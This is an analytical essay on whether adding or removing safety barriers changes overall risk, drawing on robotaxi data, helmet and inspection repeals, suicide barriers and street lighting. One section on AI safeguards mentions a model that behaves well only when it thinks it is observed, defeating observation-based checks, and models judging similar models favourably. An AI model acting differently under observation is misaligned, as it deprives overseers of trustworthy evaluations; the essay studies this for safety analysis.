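Waymo, the largest American operator, compared its cars with human drivers over 271 million miles up to June 2026. Its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, at 0.67 per million miles against 3.77 for the human benchmark. Waymo did this analysis itself, which calls for some caution, but an outside body has reached a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, studied four cities, and its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction at 68 per cent for crashes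 that people would normally report to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) adds that the reduction ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers.

On 11 November 2026 California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on 5 November. Another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and to changes that did not solve the problem.

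The ban and the crash figures are compatible. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the 82 per cent figure does not directly measure safety there. Drivers also have to work out what a row of cones or a weaving patrol car means, and software that is excellent at avoiding collisions may be poor at this.

Human drivers vary and mostly make mistakes independently, but every car in a fleet may run the same software. If one car mishandles a situation, the rest probably will too, as the three cars in one closure suggest. Replacing human drivers can therefore lower the average number of accidents while making it more likely that many vehicles fail together. An average over millions of miles reveals little about the risk of a joint failure unless one has already happened.

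Waymo has not removed people altogether, either. Remote staff help the cars when they run into trouble, and Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that there are "a lot of human components behind the scenes". The crash figures are for software with that support, so they would be a poor guide to what would happen if the company cut the support staff.

### Can an extra guard make things worse?

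The worst clear harm from an extra check so far has been wasted time. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that an extra check can also increase the danger. He wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when hiring more guards was the obvious way to protect nuclear sites, and described three ways this could backfire.

One is common-cause failure. Every guard has access, and a guard who changes sides may be able to defeat the whole system. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984. To see how the balance between protection and the risk of betrayal can shift, suppose, with invented figures, that outsiders have a 2 per cent chance of attacking a site in a given year and that each guard independently fails to stop one attack in five. Each guard also has a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of becoming a traitor whom the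 others cannot stop.

| Guards | Risk from outsiders | Risk from guards | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 0.08% | 0.20% | 0.28% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 0.30% | 0.32% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.40% | 0.40% |

The second guard is well worth having, but removing the third would make the site safer, even though the third guard stops some attacks.

Sagan's other two mechanisms are shirking, when guards relax because they expect their colleagues to stay alert, and overconfidence, when managers take more risks because they trust the backup. Overconfidence played some part in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Each joint in its booster rockets had two O-rings, the second as a backup for the first. Managers cited the backup when they approved the launch, but the cold impaired both rings.

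The usual argument for adding layers draws on the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, described for doctors in *Human Error: Models and Management* (2000). Each defence is a slice of cheese with holes that open, close and move. An accident happens only when the holes line up through every slice. In this model, another slice can block some of the remaining paths to an accident, and at worst it blocks none.

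Reason did not assume that the holes in his model were independent, though people often read it that way. He distinguished slips by the people directly involved from conditions he called latent, such as understaffing or time pressure, which start with decisions made far from the accident. One decision to cut staff can open holes in several slices at once. Sagan differs from Reason in claiming that a new slice can make holes in the old ones, as happens when adding a second nurse leads the first to stop concentrating.

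The nursing trial supports Sagan on shirking, but only for the less experienced nurses. Among experienced nurses, the second check worked roughly as the Swiss cheese model predicts. Nobody has run a comparable trial with guards at nuclear sites, and the rate at which guards turn traitor is hard to estimate, so his point about insiders is a reason to calculate the net risk, not an established result. Sagan did not hold that redundancy always fails, but his argument does rule out the common assumption that an extra layer is at least harmless and that removing one is at best neutral.

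The design of a check can weaken these effects. A machine's performance doesn't drop because a person is also checking, although that person may become less careful. Radiologists in MASAI were instructed to read the images before turning on the software's marks, which gave them less opportunity to leave the search to the AI.

### Do AI safeguards fail together?

AI companies also use layers of safeguards. They train a model to refuse harmful requests, screen its inputs and outputs, monitor its behaviour and test it before release. As with any set of barriers, how well they protect together depends largely on whether they fail on the same occasions.

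Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes, or conditions under which a technique may stop working, and concluded that many techniques share weaknesses. They analysed how the techniques are supposed to work, so their analysis cannot provide failure rates. For example, if a system behaves well only when it thinks it is being observed, every method that relies on its observed behaviour can fail at once.

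Experiments with language models support the same conclusion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they had different designs and came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models that resemble themselves. Both papers studied models that are now old, and giving the same wrong answer in an exam is quite different from failing to notice the same danger. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that a second model provides an independent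 check.

A limit on which files a system can open is less likely to fail for the same reason as a monitor that reads the system's output, because the limit does not depend on the system's honesty or on another model's judgement of it. But both may depend on the same company, and a firm that is short of time before a launch may test less, loosen permissions and leave alerts unread in the same week. Such time pressure is a latent condition in Reason's sense, and comparing the techniques alone would not reveal it.

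Better technology may make some layers unnecessary, as AI has done for most second readings of mammograms, but the substitute has to exist first. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that other methods of oversight cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning, the steps a model writes out before it answers.

A developer who hopes to retire a safeguard can follow EASA's approach and run the old and new ones side by side for a while. Comparing their logs would reveal the failures that only one of them catches, but not those that both miss, because these appear in neither log. The nursing trial avoided this problem by planting the errors, so the researchers knew how many there were to find. Developers can also plant test cases and count how many get past both safeguards, but this will underestimate the real miss rate if real failures are harder to spot than planted ones.

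## Compensating behaviour: do people take more care when a safeguard goes?

Early-career nurses in the double-checking trial caught more errors when they worked alone than when they went first in a pair. If most people respond like this, removing a safeguard does less harm than the arithmetic of barriers predicts. Much of the evidence comes from road safety, where governments have added safeguards, later removed some, and counted the deaths. Drivers sometimes compensate, but usually for only part of the change. Some repeals have done no measurable harm, though it is often unclear whether people became more careful or the safeguard had little effect to begin with.

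### Peltzman, Wilde and the offset share

In 1966 the US government issued its first car safety rules, which required seat belts and other protective equipment. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) that drivers had responded by taking more risks. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls that the rules seemed to have caused more accidents but milder ones, so the number of drivers killed did not change. His critic Robertson, in *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"* (1977), described the claim a little differently, as saying that fewer people died inside cars but more people outside them, such as pedestrians, were killed.

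The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further in 1982 with a theory called risk homeostasis, which holds that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches it, much as a thermostat keeps a room at one temperature. Under this theory, a safety device changes nothing in the long run unless it also changes the target. Wilde pointed to Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. After this seemingly dangerous change, the death rate fell for about 18 months and then returned to its old level, as if drivers had taken extra care until the new side felt normal.

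Sweden's experience is good evidence that people can compensate for an obvious new danger, and for a while more than fully. But American road deaths per head fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that people have a fixed target level of risk. The theory would predict very little if its defenders assumed that the target fell whenever the death rate did.

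The offset share measures how much of a change people undo:

offset share = 1 − (observed change ÷ change predicted if behaviour stayed fixed)

Suppose a town removes a safeguard, which would raise yearly deaths from 100 to 120 if everybody behaved as before, but deaths rise only to 108. The increase is 8 instead of the predicted 20, so the offset share is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. A share of 0 means nobody compensated, and a share of 1 is what Wilde's theory predicts. If deaths had fallen to 95, the share would be 1.25. If they had risen to 130, it would be −0.5, which would mean people had become less careful. An offset share of 0.6 would also reduce the risk multiplier for losing one of the four independent barriers described earlier from 10 to 4.6, because only 40 per cent of the increase from 1 to 10 would remain.

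Peltzman's original estimate amounts to an offset share of about 1. Later studies of the same rules found a lower share. *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits appeared to far outweigh it. *A Note on Peltzman's Theory of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. Peltzman now calls his 1975 work "primitive", but says his critics accept the basic theory and disagree with him about the size of the response in particular cases.

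These estimates all depend on a model of how many people would have died without the rules. Observing drivers directly avoids the need for one. When Newfoundland began to enforce a seat belt law, belt use rose from 16 to 77 per cent. Researchers recorded speeds, following distances, left turns and stops at amber lights there and in Nova Scotia, which then had no such law. Driving changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that Newfoundlanders slowed down on expressways. In Munich, by contrast, taxis with anti-lock brakes crashed about as often as others in the same fleet without them, apparently because their drivers relied on the brakes and took more risks. One plausible reason for the difference is that drivers feel better brakes at every junction and can use them to arrive sooner, while a belt has no noticeable effect until there is a crash.

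Nearly all of this research is about adding safeguards. People might respond differently to losing one, so the repeals of car inspection and motorcycle helmet laws are a more direct test.

### Ending car inspections

In 1976, 32 state programmes in America required a regular check of every car's brakes, tyres, lights and steering, and 18 of them had ended by 2020. New Jersey ended its safety inspections in August 2010, and Hoagland and Woolley (2018), in *It's No Accident*, looked for an effect in records of fatal crashes from 2000 to 2015.

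Hoagland and Woolley used a synthetic control, a weighted blend of other places chosen to match the place under study before the change. For total road deaths, their synthetic New Jersey was 53 per cent New York and 20 per cent Virginia, with smaller parts of Massachusetts, Rhode Island and Pennsylvania, all of which kept their inspections. If inspections had been saving lives, deaths in the real New Jersey should have risen above the synthetic figure after 2010, but they did not. The researchers then repeated the analysis for each of the other states as if it had repealed its law, and New Jersey's result fell well within the range of these results. The gap between the real and synthetic New Jersey also did not grow over the following five years, as it would have if cars had slowly fallen into disrepair. Hoagland and Woolley later helped Utah's legislature draft its own repeal.

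A trial in Norway supports the same conclusion. According to *The Impact of Periodic Passenger Vehicle Safety Inspection Programs on Roadway Fatalities* (2023), Fosser randomly assigned more than 200,000 vehicles to an inspection every year, one inspection in three years, or only Norway's existing random checks. Over three years, the groups did not differ in accidents.

The 2023 paper itself reached the opposite conclusion about the United States. It compares death rates with and without inspections in all 50 states over several decades, adjusting for nationwide trends and constant differences between states. States had 5.5 per cent fewer deaths per registered car when they required inspections, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.4 to 10.6 per cent. An analysis with more years and fewer control variables gives a reduction of 2.8 per cent.

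These results conflict less than they seem to, because an effect of a few per cent is hard to detect in one state. In New Jersey, where 564 people died on the roads in 2018, a 5.5 per cent difference would be roughly 25 to 30 deaths a year, and chance alone can move the total by that much. Pooling five years helps, but the synthetic New Jersey was an imperfect match and adds errors of its own. Finding no significant rise therefore rules out a very large increase, but not a small one.

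The studies also cover different periods. Cars were less reliable in 1980 than in 2010, and some earlier research suggests that inspections worked until the late 1970s but not afterwards. An average over four decades could show harm from repeal even if repeal is harmless now.

There are reasons to think the 5.5 per cent estimate is too high. Police recorded a vehicle defect, such as worn tyres or brakes, in just over 3 per cent of fatal crashes. Preventing all of those crashes would reduce deaths by only about 3 per cent, so the estimate can be right only if police miss many defects. They may well miss many, since officers at a crash scene have more urgent tasks than measuring tread. But states also choose when to drop inspections, and other things that affect safety may change at the same time. A further calculation in the paper, meant to correct for this, implies that inspections prevent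 a third or more of deaths, which is very hard to believe, and the paper's own diagnostic test counts against the method's assumptions. The Norwegian trial avoids this problem because it assigned cars to inspection at random, though it tested inspections only as an addition to random checks. Overall, the evidence suggests that regular inspections now prevent between zero and a few per cent of deaths.

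Compensation by drivers is only one possible explanation for a small effect. A later Norwegian study found that inspected cars had fewer defects and that cars with fewer defects had fewer accidents, yet inspection had no direct effect on accidents. Drivers may have compensated by driving more gently when they knew their brakes were poor. Alternatively, careless people may both neglect their cars and drive badly, in which case repairing their cars would not improve their driving. A University of Texas at Austin summary reports that crashes involving defective vehicles are twice as likely to be fatal, but that figure could also reflect careless driving rather than the defects themselves.

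Recent repeals may narrow the range. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Vehicle Safety Inspection Program Changes Now in Effect* (2025) confirms that most private cars there have needed no safety inspection since 1 January 2025. Asked what to expect, Subasish Das, a researcher at Texas State University, said in Marketplace's *Do Safety Inspections Make Your Car Safer* (2025) that his 2019 study had found no evidence that inspections improved safety. That study covered only fatal crashes. Texas is a much better test than New Jersey because it is so large. It had 3,642 road deaths in 2018, so an effect of 5.5 per cent would mean roughly 170 to 210 extra deaths a year, about three times the typical variation from chance.

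New Hampshire had 147 road deaths in 2018 and would see fewer than ten extra, so its data alone can settle very little. The date of its repeal is also unclear. The state suspended the annual checks in February 2026 (Bookman, *Wilton Woman Sues over End to NH Vehicle Inspections*, 2026). A federal judge had ordered the programme to continue, but nobody was inspecting cars because the state had refused to renew its only contractor's contract (Insurance Journal, *US Judge Again Refuses to Allow New Hampshire to Abolish Auto Inspections*, 2026). An appeals court paused the order in April (Bloomberg Law, *New Hampshire Cleared to Stop Enforcing Car Inspections Program*, 2026). A researcher who relied on the legal record would count some months as having inspections when none took place.

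### Repealing helmet laws

In September 2003 Pennsylvania stopped requiring motorcycle helmets for most riders aged 21 or over. *Repeal of the Pennsylvania Motorcycle Helmet Law* (Cherry, 2010) reports that 134 motorcyclists died in 2002 and 205 in 2005, a rise of 53 per cent. It also cites first-year increases of 21 per cent in Arkansas and 31 per cent in Texas after those states weakened their laws.

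Such counts mix the effect of the law with growth in riding. The Legislative Budget and Finance Committee's *Motorcyclist Injuries and Fatalities Since the 2003 Repeal* (2008) reports that Pennsylvania had 28 per cent more registered motorcycles in 2005 than in 2002. Growth alone would have raised the 134 deaths to about 171, which is just over half of the increase. The choice of years matters too, because 2002 was a fairly good year and 2005 a bad one. Over all the years the committee examined, deaths averaged 5.9 per 10,000 motorcycles both before and after the repeal. The earlier average includes an unusually deadly 2000, however. Comparing the two full years on either side of 2003 gives a small increase:

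| Pennsylvania | 2001–02 | 2004–05 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered motorcycles (yearly average) | 243,000 | 305,000 | +25% |
| Crashes per 10,000 motorcycles a year | 124 | 126 | +2% |
| Deaths (two-year total) | 266 | 363 | +36% |
| Deaths per 10,000 motorcycles a year | 5.5 | 6.0 | +9% |

Dividing by registrations would hide part of the law's effect if the repeal had attracted people to motorcycling. That seems unlikely to have mattered much, since registrations grew by 5 to 11 per cent a year before the repeal and 6 to 9 per cent afterwards.

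Mertz and Weiss (2008), in *Changes in Motorcycle-Related Head Injury Deaths, Hospitalizations, and Hospital Charges*, separated the two effects better by comparing head injuries with other injuries. A helmet protects only the head, so deaths from other injuries indicate how head-injury deaths would have changed without the repeal. Between the same pairs of years, deaths from head injuries rose by 66 per cent and deaths from other injuries by 25 per cent. Hospital admissions rose by 78 per cent for head injuries and 28 per cent for other injuries. The growth in other injuries almost exactly matches the growth in registered motorcycles, so the repeal probably explains most of the difference. Head-injury deaths were about a third higher than they would have been if they had grown at the same rate as deaths from other injuries.

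The same figures allow a rough estimate of the offset share. Mertz and Weiss report that helmet use among riders in crashes fell from 82 to 58 per cent. A review cited by Carter, Buckley and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Michigan's Partial Repeal of the Universal Motorcycle Helmet Law*, found that a helmet reduces the risk of death by 42 per cent. If an unhelmeted rider's risk is 1, a helmeted rider's is 0.58, and the average risk is:

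before: 0.82 × 0.58 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.66

after: 0.58 × 0.58 + 0.42 × 1 = 0.76

If behaviour had not changed, we would therefore expect about 15 per cent more deaths per motorcycle. The observed rise was 9 per cent, which gives an offset share of 1 − 9/15 = 0.4. But the true change could plausibly be anything from a 7 per cent fall to a 28 per cent rise, so the true share could be below 0 or above 1. Offset shares are often this uncertain because calculating them means dividing one small, noisy number by another.

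The crash rate is more informative. If riders had felt vulnerable without a helmet and ridden more carefully, they should have crashed less, but the number of crashes per motorcycle was about the same in the two years after the repeal as before it. The rate later fell to about 114 in 2006 and 2007, but it had also fallen in the years before the repeal, so this is weak evidence of a delayed response.

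Michigan made a similar change in April 2012. Carter and colleagues compared the year before with the year after and found that helmet use among riders in crashes fell from about 94 to 71 per cent. Among those admitted to trauma centres, the share with a head injury rose from 43.4 to 49.6 per cent, and the share who needed brain surgery or a similar procedure rose from 3.7 to 6.5 per cent. The share of riders in crashes who died hardly changed, from 3.3 to 3.2 per cent, although the calculation used for Pennsylvania predicts a rise of about 16 per cent. There were only about 235 deaths over the two years, too few to rule out a rise of that size.

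*Motorcycle Helmet Effectiveness in Reducing Head, Face and Brain Injuries* (Olsen, Thomas and colleagues, 2016), which compares 11 states, gives a stronger hint of compensation. In states with full laws, which covered all riders, 88 per cent of riders in crashes wore helmets, against 42 per cent in states with partial laws, which covered only some. That gap would be expected to produce about 30 per cent more deaths per crash under partial laws, but the death rates in police reports were almost the same, at 3.5 per cent of riders under partial laws and 3.4 per cent under full ones. Perhaps riders without helmets chose slower roads. However, the states with full laws also had more rural and more speed-related crashes, which would raise their death rates regardless of helmet use. Head injuries still differed as expected, affecting 30 per cent of treated riders under partial laws and 21 per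 cent under full ones.

Evidence from helmet laws is clearer. Lepard, Spagiari and colleagues pooled 13 studies in *Differences in Outcomes of Mandatory Motorcycle Helmet Legislation by Country Income Level* (2021) and found that the odds of a motorcyclist's death were 29 per cent lower with a law in force. If riders did take more risks because they were wearing helmets, the effect fell well short of cancelling the laws' benefit.

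After Michigan's repeal, helmet use among drunk riders in crashes fell from 84 to 45 per cent, a much larger drop than for riders as a whole. Using an average offset share means assuming that the people who stop using a safeguard are typical, but here they were disproportionately drunk riders, who are among those at greatest risk.

### Why one repeal did more harm than the other

Most car owners probably did not need an inspection to make them maintain their cars. Bad brakes are frightening and breakdowns are expensive, so most owners will replace worn parts eventually, with or without a deadline. Many motorcyclists, by contrast, wore helmets only because the law required it, and about a quarter of the riders in the Pennsylvania and Michigan crash data stopped wearing them when they could.

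Other safeguards also provide some of the protection that vehicle inspections do. Mechanics spot worn tyres during a service, police stop cars with broken lights, and a modern car protects its occupants even when a defect causes a crash. An unhelmeted rider has no similar backup to protect the head.

Noticing a danger is not enough to make people compensate for it. If it were, helmet repeals should have been the harmless ones, because riders know when they are not wearing a helmet, while a car owner may not know that a brake line is corroded. Sweden's drivers did take more care, but they had not chosen the new danger. Riders who take off a helmet have decided that they prefer riding without it, and they have no obvious reason to slow down.

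A repeal that does no measurable harm is therefore poor evidence that people took more care, unless someone also observed them doing so. It is even poorer evidence about removing barriers against deliberate harm. A driver with bad brakes is likely to be hurt in a crash, and so has a selfish reason to take care. A fraudster whose work AI has made cheaper is in no danger from the change, so any extra care has to come from the victims or from institutions that protect them.

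### Institutions that put a barrier back

The effort of writing a paper used to be an incidental limit on how many papers researchers submitted, and AI has greatly reduced that effort. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before peer review, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv called the cap a stopgap and complained of "thin papers of narrow scope". *Times Higher Education* reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) that October's total was 42,152, a record at the time.

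The record does not prove that the cap failed, because one month is too short to tell whether growth slowed. October has one more day than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1 per cent, compared with an average of about 3 per cent a month over the previous two years. Still, there are reasons to expect a modest effect. A limit of two papers affects only people who would have submitted three or more, and co-authors can take turns as the submitter. The effort that the cap replaces as a barrier also discouraged people from writing up results that were hardly worth the trouble, whereas the cap applies to a prolific researcher's third paper whether it is good or thin.

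### When a developer can spend safety on speed

Peltzman's argument also applies to organisations that build dangerous technology. If a new technique makes an AI system safer at any given pace of development, the developer may use the gain to move faster. A simple model shows when the extra speed would cancel the safety benefit.

Let s be the developer's speed and k the danger of the technology, and suppose that risk is k × s², so that doubling the speed quadruples the risk. The developer chooses the speed that maximises the value of speed minus c × risk, where c is the cost to the developer of each unit of risk. A safety technique then halves k. With speed fixed, risk would fall by 50 per cent. What happens instead depends on how quickly the value of extra speed runs out:

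| Value of each further doubling of speed | Change in speed | Change in risk | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because speed is already at a limit | 0 | −50% | 0 |
| Half as much as the previous doubling | +26% | −21% | 0.59 |
| The same as the previous doubling | +41% | 0 | 1 |
| Twice as much as the previous doubling | +100% | +100% | 3 |

The third row reproduces Wilde's constant risk without assuming that anyone has a target level of risk. If the value of speed is v × ln(s), the developer gains from going faster until v/s = 2cks. Multiplying both sides by s/2c gives ks² = v/2c. The left side is the risk, and k does not appear on the right, so the safety technique does not change the risk. In the fourth row, the developer responds to the technique by doubling its speed, and the risk doubles.

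The numbers are invented, and the model does not show which row describes real AI companies. A company short of chips would be closer to the first row, since it could not go much faster anyway, while one in a race where a small lead is very valuable would be closer to the last. The model also assumes that safety only affects speed, but a real company might value safety for its own sake or face rules that limit its pace.

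Changing the cost c has a different effect from changing k. In the third row, risk equals v/2c, so doubling the cost of risk to the developer, for example through legal liability, would halve the risk, even though a technique that halves the danger would leave it unchanged. In the fourth row, doubling c would cut the risk by three quarters.

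## Substitution: do people take another route?

When one route to a harm becomes easier, only the people who would not otherwise have caused that harm add to the total. Criminologists have mostly studied the reverse case, in which a route becomes harder and offenders move elsewhere, which they call displacement. In both cases, the effect on the total depends on how readily people switch.

### Counting what moved

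Suppose the lock breaks on the side gate of a railway station, where passengers can also dodge the fare through the other entrances.

| Fare dodgers per day | Side gate | Other entrances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock working | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Lock broken | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Change | +30 | −20 | +10 |

A guard at the side gate sees fare dodging quadruple, but the railway loses only ten more fares a day, because 20 of the 30 extra people at the gate used to go in elsewhere. In general:

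net change = change on this route − what moved from elsewhere

The substitution share is the part of the increase that moved, which here is 20 ÷ 30, or two thirds. A share of 0 means that every extra use is new, and a share of 1 means that the total has not changed. The effect on the total also depends on how much of the harm came by this route to begin with:

overall risk multiplier = 1 + (route's initial share of the harm) × (multiplier on the route − 1) × (1 − substitution share)

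For the station, this is 1 + 0.2 × 3 × ⅓ = 1.2. If a route accounts for 1 per cent of some harm, a tenfold increase in its use raises the total by 9 per cent if none of the extra users switched from other routes, and by 4.5 per cent if half of them did.

The formula treats every use as equally harmful, which is sometimes wrong. A burglar who no longer has to squeeze through a window may bring a van and take more.

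### Grafton Bridge

Governments seldom remove a safeguard and later restore it, but Auckland did so with the suicide barriers on Grafton Bridge. The city council removed the 60-year-old barriers in 1996, after residents complained that they were ugly and the council concluded that they did not prevent suicide attempts. After more people died there, the council installed new barriers of a better design in 2003.

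Cox, Owens and colleagues (2013), in *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, report five deaths at the bridge in the last five years with the old barriers, or 1.0 a year. Without barriers there were 19 in six years, or 3.2 a year. With the new barriers there were none from 2003 to 2006, compared with about 13 expected over four years at the rate without barriers. Coincidence might explain the rise or the fall alone, but it is unlikely to explain both.

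Many accounts give a larger increase. The abstract of *Removing bridge barriers stimulates suicides* (2009), which reports the full sequence of removal and restoration, gives a fivefold increase, as does *Effectiveness of physical barriers to prevent suicide by jumping from high-risk bridges* (Merli and Costanza, 2024). That figure matches a comparison of shorter periods, with three deaths from 1992 to 1995 and 15 from 1997 to 2000. Over the longer periods, the rise was a little more than threefold. Because there were so few deaths, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the threefold rise runs from about 1.2 to 8.5, so the data are consistent with either figure.

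Auckland had 14 suicides by the same method in 1994 and 1995, two of them at the bridge, and 14 again in 1997 and 1998, seven of them at the bridge. Deaths rose by five at the bridge and fell by five elsewhere, a substitution share of exactly 1. The rise at the bridge therefore doesn't show that more people died in Auckland as a whole.

That result is weak evidence that people switched. If nobody had switched and nothing else had changed, the later total would have been 19 instead of 14. But when the expected number of deaths is 19, a count of 14 or fewer occurs by chance about one time in seven, and the earlier count of 14 is just as uncertain. The ratio of the two totals is 1, with a confidence interval from about 0.4 to 2.3. Complete substitution and no substitution both fall well within that range.

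Of the nine people who died at the bridge in those four years, seven were living in psychiatric hospitals or residential care, compared with three of the 19 who died elsewhere. If the bridge had only drawn people away from other sites, the two groups would probably be more alike. The difference suggests that at least some of the deaths at the bridge would not otherwise have happened, though the groups are small.

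NZ Herald's *Removing barriers blamed for 14 suicides* reports that researchers estimated keeping the barriers could have saved 14 lives. The old rate implies six deaths, and 19 occurred. The difference of 13 is close to the researchers' figure, so their estimate seems to be based on a substitution share of 0, which the data allow but do not establish.

### Longer follow-ups and wider areas

Pooling several cities reduces the problem of small numbers. *The effectiveness of structural interventions at suicide hotspots*, by Pirkis, Spittal and colleagues, combined nine studies of barriers and similar measures. Suicides fell by 86 per cent at the protected sites and rose by 44 per cent at other sites nearby. Overall, they fell by 28 per cent (confidence interval 13 to 40 per cent). In the studies that counted both, the protected sites had averaged 3.4 deaths a year and the nearby sites 2.8,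 so there were about 3.0 fewer deaths a year at the protected sites and 1.2 more at the nearby ones. The substitution share was therefore about 0.4.

Toronto accounts for half of the deaths at nearby sites after the measures, and its early results looked like complete substitution. Deaths at one viaduct fell from about nine a year to none, but the city's total for the method did not fall because deaths at other sites increased. Merli and Costanza report that when the same researchers looked again seven years later, the early rise of 63 per cent at other bridges had become a fall of 20 per cent, and the citywide total had dropped. The researchers attributed the early rise to news coverage. With the later Toronto data, the pooled substitution share would probably be well below 0.4.

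In Washington, too, a 37-year record shows a shift to other bridges that lasted only a year. But much else changes in a city during a decade of follow-up, so a drop in suicides at other bridges may have nothing to do with the barrier.

Dwyer, Spittal and colleagues (2023), in *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate*, extended the count to all of the Australian state of Victoria. Before 2009, one bridge in Melbourne accounted for about 40 per cent of the state's suicides by this method. Workers finished a barrier there in 2011, and as of January 2023 nobody had died there since. The researchers report that deaths by this method fell by 65 per cent across the state, with declines at other bridges too. If that is right, the substitution share was negative, because closing one route also reduced the use of others. They suggest that the barrier may have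 led people to talk and think less about the method.

However, the 65 per cent is a comparison with a fitted time trend. In the raw numbers, deaths at places other than bridges rose from 93 in the 110 months before the work to 143 in the 105 months after it, or from about 10 to 16 a year. In the statistical model, population growth and an upward trend that would have continued anyway account for this rise. If part of the rise was substitution that built up gradually, the model would have included it in the trend.

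A cruder measure, which does not rely on the fitted trend, is the method's share of all suicides in Victoria. That share fell from 4.6 to 3.6 per cent. If the deaths at the bridge had been prevented and nothing else had changed, it would have fallen to about 2.7 per cent, so by this measure substitution offset roughly half of the effect. This would overstate substitution if the method was becoming more common for other reasons. The Victorian data support a net fall in deaths by this method, but the size of the fall depends heavily on what would have happened without the barrier.

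It is even harder to learn whether people turned to other methods. Total suicides in Victoria stayed close to the predicted trend, with a ratio of 1.01 and an interval from 0.93 to 1.11. But the bridge had accounted for only about 2 per cent of suicides in the state, so the total would have looked much the same even if the barrier had saved everybody. Counting deaths over a wider area captures more of the substitution, but it also includes more unrelated deaths, which can hide the effect.

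On balance, the barriers very probably save lives. Suicidal crises often pass, and Pirkis and colleagues note that people who survive an attempt of this kind rarely go on to die by suicide. A barrier gives someone in crisis time to reconsider and others time to help. Crisis lines in many countries offer free, confidential help to anyone thinking about suicide.

### Darker streets

From about 2009, many English and Welsh councils dimmed their street lights or switched them off for part of the night to save money and cut carbon emissions. Residents worried about crashes and crime. In *The effect of reduced street lighting on road casualties and crime*, Steinbach, Perkins and colleagues analysed police data from 62 local authorities and found no evidence that any of the changes affected collisions at night. Crime in areas with part-night lighting was 0.96 times the expected level, with a confidence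 interval from 0.86 to 1.06, which makes a large increase unlikely.

The result for lights that stayed off all night is nearly useless because its interval runs from 0.01 to 2.75, so crime might have almost vanished or nearly tripled. NIHR, the British health research body that funded the work, points out that only five of the authorities had switched lights off completely, and only 0.7 per cent of the night-time collisions happened on those roads. The researchers also did not measure whether people avoided dark streets. If fear keeps residents at home, crime may remain level even though they are worse off.

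The crime figures covered whole neighbourhoods, which could hide crime moving from one street to the next. *Absence of Street Lighting May Prevent Vehicle Crime* (Tompson, Steinbach and colleagues, 2022) therefore examined individual stretches of road in the Thames Valley, west of London. Of the 33,804 stretches, 815 had their lights off between midnight and six at some point from 2004 to 2013. Relative to daytime thefts, night-time thefts from vehicles fell to 0.56 times their previous level on the darkened streets and rose to 1.55 times on neighbouring streets where the lights stayed on.

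Tompson and colleagues think thieves moved to where they could see. A thief needs light to tell whether a car contains anything worth stealing, and a torch on a dark street attracts attention. Contrary to the usual assumption about lighting, the light here was helping thieves, and turning it off created a barrier.

But the ratios exaggerate how much thieves moved, because daytime thefts were changing too. Over all hours, thefts from vehicles fell by 14 per cent on the neighbouring streets. About 64 per cent of such thefts in the region happened at night. If the share was the same on these streets, night-time thefts there hardly changed, while daytime thefts fell by about a third. The same calculation for the darkened streets gives a fall of about a quarter at night and a rise of about a third by day. Some thieves may well have moved to the neighbouring streets, since night-time thefts there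 might otherwise have fallen as daytime thefts did. But others may have changed their hours, or the daytime changes may have had another cause.

For the darkened and neighbouring streets together, thefts from vehicles at all hours were 10 per cent lower than expected, though the interval just includes no change. All the recorded types of crime together were 17 per cent lower. That is reassuring, but some of the fall was in daytime crime, which switching off the lights at midnight would not obviously prevent, so something else was probably improving on those streets.

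### Why harmless removals can mislead

Councils chose streets selectively, and may have darkened those where the lights mattered least. Tompson and colleagues list places that one council exempted from its part-night scheme, such as major junctions, town centres that were busy at night, roads where lighting prevented accidents, and areas near pubs where crime might rise. In Scimex's *Streetlights may help, not hinder, vehicle crime*, the project's leader, Phil Edwards, says that many authorities had introduced such schemes on quiet residential and rural roads with very little use after midnight.

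Suppose a town has 100 streets, and street lights prevent two crimes a year on each of 20 streets and none on the other 80. A sensible council starts with the 80, turning off the lights on 50 of them, and crime does not rise. Someone then proposes turning off the rest, citing the first 50 as proof that it is safe. Turning off the lights on the next 30 streets also makes no difference, but turning them off on the last 20 adds 40 crimes a year.

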